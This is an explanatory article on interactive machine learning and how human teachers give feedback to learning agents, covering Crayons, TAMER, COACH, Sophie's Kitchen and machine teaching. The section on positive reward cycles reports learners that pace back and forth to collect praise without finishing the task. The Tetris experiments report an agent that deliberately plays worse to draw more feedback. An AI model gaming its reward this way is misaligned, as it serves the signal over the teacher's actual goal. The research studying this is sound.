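# Transparency and Two-Way Communication Between Human Teachers and Learning Machines

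## How people teach machines interactively

In interactive machine learning, a person gives a machine some input, sees the changed model soon afterwards, and chooses the next input in response. The person might paint over part of a photograph, press a button to reward a robot, or steer a robot's arm through a task. This person, the teacher, usually has no expertise in machine learning. The machine, or learner, can be a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), a software agent, a robot or a language model.

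Information flows both ways between a human teacher and a learning machine. The teacher gives feedback, such as rewards, labels or corrections, and the learner gives signals whenever it acts, hesitates or displays a prediction. Transparency is how well the learner's signals show the teacher what it has learned, what it predicts and where it is uncertain. This matters because the teacher chooses each lesson based on what the learner seems to have learned, and will choose the wrong one if that impression is mistaken.

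### From fixed datasets to short cycles

Most machine learning involves little interaction with subject experts. In the usual workflow, as Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe it in *Power to the People*, machine-learning specialists collect a dataset, decide which features of the data to use, choose an algorithm, tune it, assess the result and start again. They consult subject experts only between rounds. In one project, specialists grouped protein structures into clusters and then met with biochemists, who told them that two proteins belonged apart or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings and recomputed everything for the next meeting. They found this so slow that they wrote new algorithms to let a person try many clusterings in one sitting.

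Interactive machine learning shortens the cycle between a person's input and the model's update. Amershi and colleagues define it by model updates that are rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). These properties let the teacher see which input caused which change, so even someone who doesn't know how the algorithm works can teach by trial and error. Nobody can trace changes this way when a month of input is applied at once and produces a quite different model. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a course at MIT, Knox added that the person must be teaching on purpose, which rules out a website that quietly adapts to its visitors' clicks.

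The standard early example of interactive machine learning is Crayons, which Fails and Olsen presented in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003). The term had already appeared as the title of a paper on letting users build classifiers, *Interactive machine learning* (2001). Crayons lets a designer build a classifier for camera images by painting on sample photographs. To track a hand, for example, she creates two "crayons", Skin and Background, dabs a little of each onto a photograph, and asks for a classifier. One to three seconds later, the tool colours every pixel according to the current classification, in a semi-transparent layer over the photograph and her paint.

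In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels too much of the image as Background and misses much of the hand. The designer paints Skin on the parts it missed. The second classifier finds most of the hand but labels some of the background as Skin, so she paints Background there. The third is good enough. She never has to guess which examples to add, because she can see the classifier's mistakes on the screen and paint over them.

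Crayons uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on about 175 colour measurements per pixel. To save time, it looks for the cut-off of each test only among the middle fifth of the values. This search is much faster but produces a somewhat worse tree. Fails and Olsen judged the trade-off worthwhile because designers can see and repair errors immediately.

Five briefly trained users each built four classifiers with Crayons, reaching 98% agreement with a hand-labelled standard. On average, the skin classifier took them 5 minutes 20 seconds and a laser-spot classifier 39 seconds. Users who painted a little between frequent rounds of retraining finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds. Four of the five said they had mainly watched for what the classifier was getting right and wrong. The sample was very small, and nobody used a version of Crayons that hid the classifier's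 answers. The timings therefore show that repeated painting and retraining works, but not how much of the speed came from seeing those answers.

### What the teacher gives and what the teacher sees

Painting pixels is a kind of labelling. People can also teach machines in other ways, and each gives the teacher a different view of the learner when the designer adds no special display.

| Input | What the teacher does | What the teacher sees by default |
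|---|---|---|
| Label | Names the right category for an example | Often just the next example |
| Evaluative feedback | Rewards or punishes what the learner did | The learner's actions as they happen |
| Guidance | Indicates what the learner should do or attend to next | The next action, which may or may not follow the hint |
| Correction | Adjusts a particular error | The error, then the next attempt |
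| Demonstration | Performs the task, or steers the robot through it | The teacher's own performance |
| Preference | Picks the better of two behaviours | Both behaviours, but not which one the learner expected to win |

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues compare the strengths and limits of each kind of input. Demonstrations are concrete and suit complex tasks, but the teacher must be able to do the task. Evaluative feedback is easy to give, but punishing a robot does not show it what it should have done. Preferences help when a person can tell which of two options is better but cannot score either. They fail when both options are bad. For example, someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton may have no useful opinion about which of two uncomfortable gaits is better.

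Learning from reward is more transparent to the teacher than learning from demonstration. An agent that learns from reward has to act in order to learn, so the teacher can watch its behaviour throughout, while a robot that only watches demonstrations gives the teacher no sign of what it has learned. Baraka and colleagues point out that in much of the research on demonstrations, people supply all the examples before any learning happens. The teacher therefore cannot know whether a new demonstration fills a gap or repeats an earlier one.

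### Policy, reward, value and uncertainty

A very small example shows why a lot stays hidden even when a robot's behaviour is in plain view. A robot is in a corridor of three tiles, with "far" on the left, "near" in the middle and a charger on the right. It can move left or right, but moving left from the far tile only bumps the wall. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Every other move earns 0.

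A policy is the learner's current rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy here is to go right. The value of an action is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.75, going right from the near tile is worth 1, going right from the far tile is worth 0.75, and going left from the far tile, which wastes a step, is worth about 0.56. A robot that had these numbers would take the action with the highest value.

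A robot first has to discover the value of each move. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) explains Q-learning, a common algorithm for doing this, to non-specialists. Every value can start at zero. After each move, the algorithm shifts that move's value part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. Suppose a robot starts two tiles to the left of a charger, reaching the charger earns a reward of 1, the shift is 0.3 of the gap, and the discount factor is 0.75. When the robot first reaches the charger by chance, the value of going right from the near tile rises from 0 to 0.3, and no other value changes. The next time the robot passes through, the value of going right from the far tile rises to only 0.0675.

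Uncertainty is a number the learner computes to measure how unsure it is of a prediction or an action. A crude version counts the actions whose values are about as high as the best one. After the first success, the count is one on the near tile, where a single action has the highest value, and two on the far tile, where the robot still chooses between two actions at random. If that first lucky run happened to go straight down the corridor, it would look exactly like the run of a robot that had mastered the task. The teacher could tell the difference only by seeing the values or something that depends on them.

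### Learning a person's judgement, and learning a person's goal

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008) introduced in *TAMER*, trains an agent with human reward alone. The teacher watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the reward the teacher would give for action a in situation s, and normally takes the action with the highest prediction. When a reward h arrives, the agent computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the function to reduce it. When no reward arrives, it changes nothing, since the teacher may just have looked away. Unlike Q-learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive teacher has already considered the consequences, so each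 key press works as a label on recent behaviour. To allow for the teacher's reaction time in a driving task where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, they spread the credit for each key press over what the agent had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Nine people also taught TAMER agents to play the video game Tetris, and after two practice runs their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The TAMER agents learned faster than the best automatic methods in the comparison but peaked far lower, since those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

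Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a person's demonstrated behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In apprenticeship learning, a version due to Abbeel and Ng that Knox and Stone summarise, the algorithm infers a reward function from a period of human control and then trains the agent on it. Roughly, the algorithm estimates how much the person cares about each feature of the situation, finds the best policy under that estimate, compares the result with the demonstration, and revises the estimate until the two match closely. This is useful because a goal carries over to new situations where copied movements would fail. In an early case that Thomaz describes, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by reinforcement learning, with a human demonstration supplying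 the starting point for the reward function. However, many goals fit the same behaviour. If a teacher steers the corridor robot right twice, she may want it at the charger or at the right-hand wall, or she may just like it to move right. Another demonstration with the charger somewhere else would help show which, but she has no reason to give it unless she knows that the robot's estimate of her goal is uncertain.

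### How transparency became a research question

People had been rewarding software agents and robotic dogs for some years before anyone systematically studied what the teacher could see. In the mid-2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal at the MIT Media Lab made this a research programme, which they called "socially guided machine learning" and modelled on how adults teach children. Thomaz argued that a good instructor keeps a mental model of what the learner understands, and that the learner helps by showing confusion, attention or understanding, which machines mostly did not do.

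In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal placed existing work on a spectrum. At one end, black-box algorithms treated data the same whether or not a human had supplied it. Further along, systems accepted human input, often from an expert and in a special format. Thomaz and Breazeal wanted a partnership in which the learning process also informs the teacher, and they called the ways a learner can communicate the state of its internal process transparency.

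In Thomaz and Breazeal's computer game Sophie's Kitchen, 18 people used a mouse to reward and punish a simulated cook learning to bake a cake. The players changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the cook learned, but the game used ordinary Q-learning, which gave them few clues. A punishment in Q-learning has no visible effect until the agent is back in the same situation, which can take a long time. Thomaz and Breazeal suspected that players took this delay to mean the agent was ignoring them.

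They then changed the agent so that it paused before acting to accept guidance about which object to use. During the pause, it looked for one second at the object of each action it was still considering. Many looks meant that many candidate actions had nearly equal value, so the agent's gaze showed the crude measure of uncertainty from the corridor. Experimenters could now switch this signal on and off and measure the teaching in each case. Thomaz's thesis went on to studies with 200 people, using modified versions of the game and a robot called Leonardo. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz and Cakmak, later continued the work with another robot, Junior.

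Transparency problems came up again when TAMER moved from the screen to a physical robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal had people train the robot Nexi with two reward buttons. According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), they concluded that anyone teaching a robot this way should expect to deal with such problems.

### Where human teaching stands in 2026

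Baraka and colleagues write that no robot is yet "teachable" by its users in the way that a pet, a child or a junior colleague is. Their household robot, which asks the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car, is hypothetical. They worry that the field is moving instead towards general-purpose robots trained on enormous collections of recorded data. Language models train on trillions of samples, and a robot recording 30 frames a second would need more than a thousand years to gather as many. Even if fleets of robots close that gap, the first robots in people's homes will have to learn from much less data.

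Their definition of human-interactive robot learning has four conditions: a robot and a human interact, the robot gets better at a task as a result, the human influences the robot's behaviour, and the robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the human's input. The last condition requires signals from the learner, which a designer might otherwise treat as optional.

The most widespread use of human teaching, reinforcement learning from human feedback, falls short of that standard. Developers of language models ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, train a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is closely related to TAMER, since both fit a model of human judgement and then favour behaviour that the model rates highly. But the people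 making the comparisons usually do not see the language model change after each choice, so they cannot adapt the next choice to what it has just learned. Baraka and colleagues note the similarity to TAMER and say that this work still lacks the interactive, real-time component.

Researchers are also still learning what people would do if the interface did not constrain them. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medication across a table. The videos showed each robot early, midway and late in training, and the researchers asked people how they would help. The 204 answers included evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstrations and plain information, such as a map of the room. Some people chose to hold back and let the robot carry on. The participants did not teach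 the robots, so the study records what people are inclined to do, and they may act differently once a robot responds. They judged the robots by their improvement over earlier attempts as well as by whether they had done the task. One participant who saw a robot still short of its goal remarked that its aim had "improved a lot".

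## How teachers respond to the learner's progress

Before judging any display of a learner's state, a designer needs to know how people teach without one. In the first experiment with Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game, players saw what the simulated cook did but not the values behind its actions. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, logged every action and reward in 18 players' sessions and interviewed the players afterwards.

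### Eighteen people and a simulated cook

Sophie, the cook, has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with an automatic penalty. Players dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. The instructions said that players could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could click on an object to make a message about it. The game recorded these clicks, but the learning algorithm ignored them and treated every reward alike.

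Each player trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. An experimenter then tested whether the agent could bake the cake alone and paid the player between $5 and $10 depending on the result. All but one player succeeded. Players rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 3.7 on a seven-point scale, so some were not novices. A software error interrupted four sessions, so parts of the analysis cover only 13 people.

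Players rewarded Sophie more often over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected rewards to become less frequent as players got used to the game. Counting positive and negative messages together, players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and by the end of the third quarter many were responding to roughly every action. In interviews, players said they had sent more messages once they realised these were helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described an agent that improved in sudden jumps, which is a fair description of Q-learning, since progress tends to show only when the agent starts again after a failure. This delay in visible progress is unfortunate because a Q-learning agent benefits more from early rewards than late ones.

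Players also used rewards to say things that the algorithm could not interpret. Eight of them gave most of their object rewards to something other than the object Sophie had just used. To check whether players were suggesting what to use next, Thomaz and colleagues looked at moments when Sophie faced the shelf and a player rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray on it. Sophie had done nothing with either object that deserved praise, so the reward could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players did this at least sometimes, despite the instructions. Many then stopped giving object rewards before the end of the session and told the interviewers, correctly, that these "did not seem to be working".

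Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a dedicated way to guide the agent, in the version of the game where it pauses before acting. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), letting people advise the agent on its actions as well as reward it further improved its performance. A good hint immediately narrows the agent's choices, so performance could have improved even if people got no better at giving rewards. The result does show that the original game had been discarding useful input.

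### Why feedback rose in the kitchen and fell in Mario

Li and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent, by key press, to play a version of Super Mario Bros. In the 498 sessions they analysed, feedback became more frequent at first and then fell sharply. They report that earlier studies of TAMER had also found copious feedback early in training and very little later.

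Both experiments therefore begin with a rise and differ only afterwards. One likely reason for the difference is when the sessions ended. Sophie's teachers stopped once they thought the agent was ready, and the published trend covers only the first three quarters of their sessions. Mario's teachers had to fill 15 minutes, so some presumably kept watching an agent that no longer needed much correcting.

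The agents also learned at very different speeds. When Li trained the Mario agent, it reached a score of 120 within 12 attempts, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm needed about 500 attempts to do as well. A Mario teacher could see early on that key presses worked, and could soon have no obvious mistakes left to correct. A Sophie player might watch the agent ruin several cakes before getting the same evidence.

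Li and colleagues suggest the simpler reason that people get tired of pressing keys. They hoped a camera could replace the keys. A neural network used two seconds of video to predict whether a player was pressing the approval or the disapproval key. Its accuracy was 66% in the basic version of the experiment and 78% among players who competed with family or friends and believed their expressions counted. But the test used only moments when somebody pressed a key, so it is unclear what could be learned from players' faces once they stop pressing keys.

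A drop in feedback doesn't necessarily mean the teacher is satisfied, either. Once Mario could run to the right, which earns most of the points, players began teaching harder behaviors such as picking up a mushroom, which earns none. To do so, they had to undo some of the running, and the agent's score went down. The two experiments differ in game, algorithm, participants and session length, and they don't show how much each difference contributed.

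### Teachers, critics and a misbehaving agent

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues varied the conditions under which students taught TAMER agents to play Tetris. The students rated each placement of a piece from −4 to +4 by pressing keys. In the first experiment, 27 students knew that the agent was learning from them, and 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. Some of the researchers expected the students who knew to make less effort as soon as the agent played tolerably well, and others expected them to pay closer attention.

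The two groups gave feedback at similar rates and produced agents of similar skill. Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. The data favoured "no difference" by more than four to one for both feedback rate and agent skill.

This counts against the idea that people keep giving feedback because they see it working, since someone critiquing a recording cannot expect to change it. But the instructions weaken this evidence, because they asked participants to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which left little room for deciding whether to respond. For the second experiment, Knox and colleagues changed the instructions to ask people to press a key only if they felt it was necessary.

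That experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by behaving badly. The agent tracked the recent rate of feedback, weighted heavily towards the last few moves. When the rate dropped, the agent became more likely to choose a placement that it predicted its teacher would dislike. Thirty people taught this agent. Another 30 taught an agent that misbehaved to a similar degree, but in response to the feedback of somebody in the first group rather than that of its own teacher. A further 19 taught an agent that always made the move it rated best. Knox and colleagues predicted that bad behaviour would attract more feedback, and that the extra feedback would produce a better player.

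Across all participants, the rate of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, and the agents that always made their best move learned to play significantly better than the others. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, reasoning that nobody can notice misbehaviour in an agent that plays badly anyway. Among these people, those whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than those with well-behaved agents (10 people versus 16), but the difference was only marginally significant.

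Knox and colleagues conclude that lowering the quality of an agent's actions is a way to increase feedback. Their data support this less strongly than they claim, because choosing participants by their results can itself create a difference between groups. Even in the chosen group, the extra feedback did not produce better agents. They suggest that feedback on poor moves helps an agent tell bad moves from worse ones, which is little use in finding the best move, and that frustrated teachers may have rated less carefully. A designer who measures success by the number of key presses could easily get more feedback but worse agents.

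### Praise usually outweighs punishment

In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most players already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the bias can't be explained only as praise for the learner's improvement. Thomaz and colleagues offered two other explanations. Players may have been encouraging the agent, and several said they thought it would learn better from positive messages. Or they may have stopped punishing because punishment had no visible effect. To address this, Thomaz and colleagues proposed that the agent undo its last action after a punishment where possible, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up, so that the teacher could see it had received the message.

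Knox and colleagues also found more positive than negative feedback in every group of their Tetris experiments. A TAMER agent adjusts to punishment immediately, so teachers' sense that the learner ignores punishment cannot fully explain the imbalance. In the Mario experiment, however, the two kinds of feedback were nearly balanced, with 107,395 positive signals and 99,702 negative ones.

The bias disappeared in an experiment by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They showed 39 people every possible move on a grid of nine tiles, each made by a different virtual dog, and asked them to respond on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few delicious treats. The average response was almost exactly zero. These people had no continuing pupil to encourage, and the moves they saw included every available mistake.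 The bias therefore seems to depend on teaching one learner over time, or on the mix of good and bad actions that a real learner produces. It makes the zero point of the scale unreliable, because faint praise from a teacher who praises most things may signal disapproval.

### Judging the learner against its own past

TAMER relies on the teacher having a stable opinion of each action in each situation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people have such opinions. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. The experimenters told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green, alright dogs took a needlessly long detour around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

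For two rounds, each dog behaved as described. In the third round, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the feedback people gave, on a scale from −50 to +50, for the first step of that round. The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to reward it in a dog that had been bad and to punish it in the others. Such feedback is called policy-dependent because it depends on the learner's current policy as well as on the action.

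MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by how often the learner currently chooses each one in that situation. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's current average in that situation.

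Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with fixed values of 5 and 1. If it picks each half the time, its average is 3, so the better action scores +2 and the worse one −2 relative to that average. Once it picks the better action three times out of four, its average is 4 and that action scores only +1. When it picks the better action every time, its average is 5 and the action scores 0, because the learner has no room left to improve, even though the action is still worth 5.

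If a third action is worth 3, a learner that nearly always takes the action worth 1 deserves about +2 for trying it, while a learner that always takes the action worth 5 deserves −2. Animal trainers similarly reward rough approximations of a trick at first and later reward only the trick itself. The formula also captures how trainers give the largest rewards for the largest improvements and phase rewards out once the animal has learned.

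The dogs' detour is a test of the formula, and it passes only in part:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback for its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: walks through the green | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: takes the detour | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: takes the shortest route | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it when it was a decline. But an alright dog that took the detour again was performing exactly at its own average, which should earn neither reward nor punishment, and people punished it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The participants knew that a shorter route existed and that their job was to teach it. They seem to have judged the dog against that goal as well as against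 its own past performance.

The prediction that praise fades to nothing has a similar problem. In a second set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had 37 people teach a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's improvement was scripted, but all the participants believed it was responding to them. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog got better but stayed clearly positive. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven consecutive days. After that, a correct step on the way to the goal still earned about 0.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1, whereas the formula would give zero.

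### When an algorithm takes relative feedback for a fixed score

Policy-dependent feedback causes problems for an algorithm designed as if each action had one true score. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they first gave it a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball. They then taught it to move forward when it saw an orange-topped cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward, it moved forward.

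Invented numbers can show why. Suppose the burst taught the robot to predict a reward of 4 for staying still, and the cylinder lesson taught it to predict 2 for moving forward. With both objects in view, the robot stays still because that action has the higher predicted reward. A single reward of 1 is then smaller than the robot predicted, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still. Once that prediction falls below 2, the robot moves forward, so the teacher's praise for staying still has caused it to stop doing so.

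Ho and colleagues' participants kept responding but with less enthusiasm, which can harm TAMER's learning. Silence would have done no harm, because TAMER learns nothing from it.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for such teachers, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have two parts: an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. When feedback f arrives for action a in situation s, the algorithm changes the policy's adjustable parameters θ by

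Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions having more chances to collect feedback. Any positive f, however small, makes the action more likely, and any negative f makes it less likely. An f of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so a teacher can let praise fade out without damaging what the learner has learned. In the TurtleBot case, the single reward would simply have made staying still more likely.

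With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of the five. The trainer was always one of the researchers, who deliberately used the fading rewards and other animal-training methods that COACH supports. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the failure can happen but weak evidence of how often ordinary teachers would cause it.

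COACH has limits of its own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same update but allows only −1, 0 or +1 as feedback, so the teacher can show the direction of a change but not its size. The algorithm also needs a setting for the teacher's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while just over a second suited the task and trainers in the 2019 paper. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when feedback matches the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds that teachers might plausibly give.

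An agent that tries to maximize the sum of its teacher's rewards can fail in a different way. In Ho and colleagues' task, the dog should follow a path around two sides of the grid to a house, staying out of the garden. If a teacher gives +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step back, a dog that goes back and forth gains 0.5 each round trip. If it gives future rewards enough weight, it should never enter the house. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

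In the experiment with isolated moves, 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that would have made at least one loop worthwhile, by their own judgement of what the dog would prefer. One six-step loop took the dog along the path, back through the garden and round to the start. It earned an average total of +1.20, where a treat was worth 1.

Reinforcement learning has a standard protection against such loops. The designer gives every situation a score and rewards the learner when the score rises, so that moving back cancels the reward for moving forward, after discounting for delay. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee requires those scores to stay the same throughout training. Human teachers break this guarantee because they penalize backward steps too little and change their standards as the learner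 improves.

Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 180 participants, in which people taught learners that did respond to feedback. Some learners maximised reward. Others treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. They started with a list of possible target behaviours and, after each piece of feedback, gave more weight to the behaviours that would explain it. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as evidence reliably went on to enter the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth, collecting more praise.

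In simulations, a teacher could teach every type of learner, including the reward maximisers, by giving a large reward for arriving, punishing wrong moves and giving no reward for the steps in between. On average, the human teachers did not discover a method like this in their ten simulated days. They showed no sign of cutting the rewards for intermediate steps more when the learner exploited those rewards. In one experiment they gave larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet made no important difference.

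### What teachers are responding to

Thomaz and colleagues' interviews suggest that people teach more when they see evidence that teaching works. This fits the object rewards, which people abandoned after finding that clicking on a bowl had no special effect. However, the teachers of the pacing dogs spent days praising them for walking along the path, even though this was visibly failing to get them into the house. Perhaps these teachers persisted because the praise kept the dogs on the path, and this partial success hid the fact that the dogs were misreading the praise.

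The detour experiment most clearly supports a different account, in which teachers judge an action relative to the learner's current skill. People rewarded a step by one dog and punished the same step by another. Seeing that feedback works might lead people to give more of it, but would not explain this difference. Tiredness cannot explain it either, because all three groups had trained for the same number of rounds. Tiredness is still a good explanation for some of the decline in the Mario experiment, which did not vary the learner's skill independently of the time spent.

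Ho and colleagues argue that feedback is communication. On this view, a reward is a message that the step was right, and the teacher expects the learner to work out the intended behaviour from such messages. This explains why people keep praising a dog that already performs perfectly, and why they create loops that a reward maximiser would exploit. It also fits an experiment with 80 people that found no detectable difference between a scale of physical rewards and punishments, from shocks to biscuits, and one with only praise and scolding. In related experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicated something.

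The simplest version of this account, in which right steps get a reward and wrong ones a punishment, cannot explain why a detour is right for one dog and wrong for another, or why teachers praise a dog less as it improves. It also describes only some teachers. In the experiment with isolated moves, 15 of the 39 participants roughly followed this rule, but 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of some of the same data, suggested extending the model to include the teacher's beliefs about what the learner has learned so far. This would bring the communication account close to MacGlashan and colleagues' view, because what is worth telling a listener depends on what the listener already knows.

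Research on ordinary conversation also considers the listener's reply, which the other accounts leave out. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argued in *Grounding in Communication* (1991) that speakers look for evidence, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or a relevant answer, that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. They called this process grounding. Speakers move on once they have this evidence, and often repeat or rephrase if they don't get it.

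Sophie's players, who sent more and more messages to an agent that never acknowledged one, resemble speakers who cannot tell whether anyone is listening. The Mario players saw results sooner and then went quiet. Grounding also explains why Thomaz and colleagues thought an undo action might help, since it would acknowledge the teacher's message. But the Tetris experiment is a problem for this account too, because people gave as much feedback to a recording, which cannot acknowledge anything, as to a live learner. A proper test would keep the learning identical and vary only whether the agent acknowledges each message, and none of these experiments did that.

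On present evidence, designers can most safely assume that feedback is a message that teachers adjust to how skilled they believe the learner is. There is far less evidence that visible progress makes people teach more, and it comes mainly from 18 players' rising reward rates and their comments about those rates.

When teachers adapt their feedback to the learner's progress, its accuracy depends on how well they judge that progress. In Ho and colleagues' scripted lessons, people rated the dog's ability from its movements alone, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. For its improvement from one day to the next, the correlation was only 0.44, even though the world had just nine tiles and every step was visible. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that to give exactly the right feedback, a teacher would have to know the learner's policy, which in practice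 they can only estimate from its actions. Suppose that a teacher watches a lucky run and concludes that the learner's average is already 5 when it is really 3. An action worth 5 should get +2 but gets 0, so a learner that uses COACH makes no change even though it could still improve.

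## When knowing the learner's state improves teaching

Teachers adjust their feedback to the progress they think the learner is making, and they often misjudge that progress. Machine teaching, a branch of learning theory, offers a way to measure how much better knowledge of the learner would help. It studies how few examples a teacher needs if she knows both the right answer and how the learner learns. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a learner that must find a threshold on a line from 0 to 1. Points below the threshold are labeled "no", and all other points are labeled "yes".

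Suppose the threshold is at 0.3 and the learner has to place it to within 0.01. If examples arrive at random, it needs about 100, because 100 random points lie about 0.01 apart on average and the threshold could be anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A learner that chooses its own questions can ask about the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer halves that range, so seven questions narrow it to 1/128, or about 0.008. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples. She labels 0.296 "no" and 0.304 "yes", and any threshold that fits both is close enough.

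Greater precision widens the gap. To get within 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples or 10 questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) explains the difference in bits, where one bit of information halves the remaining possibilities. A learner that asks a yes-or-no question doesn't know what the answer will be, so it gains at most one bit per question on average. A teacher who knows the answer can choose an example that rules out three quarters or more of the possibilities.

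### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

The two-example lesson works only if the learner treats the examples as the teacher expects. Zhu and colleagues show what can go wrong with a learner that fits a line through the origin, y = θx. Say the teacher wants it to learn a slope θ of 2, so she shows it one point on that line, x = 1 and y = 2. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gets the slope exactly right. Ridge regression, a common variant, deliberately shrinks the slope towards zero. From a single point, its estimate is

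θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

where λ sets how strongly it shrinks. If λ is 1, the learner ends up with a slope of 1, half of what the teacher wanted. A teacher who knows this can exaggerate and show it y = 4, which produces a slope of exactly 2. But if she shows the exaggerated point to the ordinary learner, that learner will get a slope of 4.

A teacher who doesn't know λ cannot be sure of teaching the exact slope with any finite set of examples. But she can test the learner. If she shows it y = 2 at x = 1 and it then predicts 1 for the same point, she can work out that λ is 1 and correct for it.

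Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, calculated the effect of such errors when the learner is estimating an average. The learner starts with a guess and moves it towards each new example. Suppose the correct average monthly rent is $1,000, and the learner starts at $600 and gives this guess as much weight as one example. A teacher who knows this shows it a rent of $1,400, which brings its estimate to exactly $1,000.

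If the learner really started at $800, the same example takes it to $1,100. The teacher believes the lesson is over, so from then on she shows only rents of $1,000. The learner's error falls to $67 after the second example, $50 after the third and $20 after the ninth, but never reaches zero. Melo and colleagues found a similar slow decline when the teacher was wrong about how much weight the learner gave its starting guess, or about which algorithm it used.

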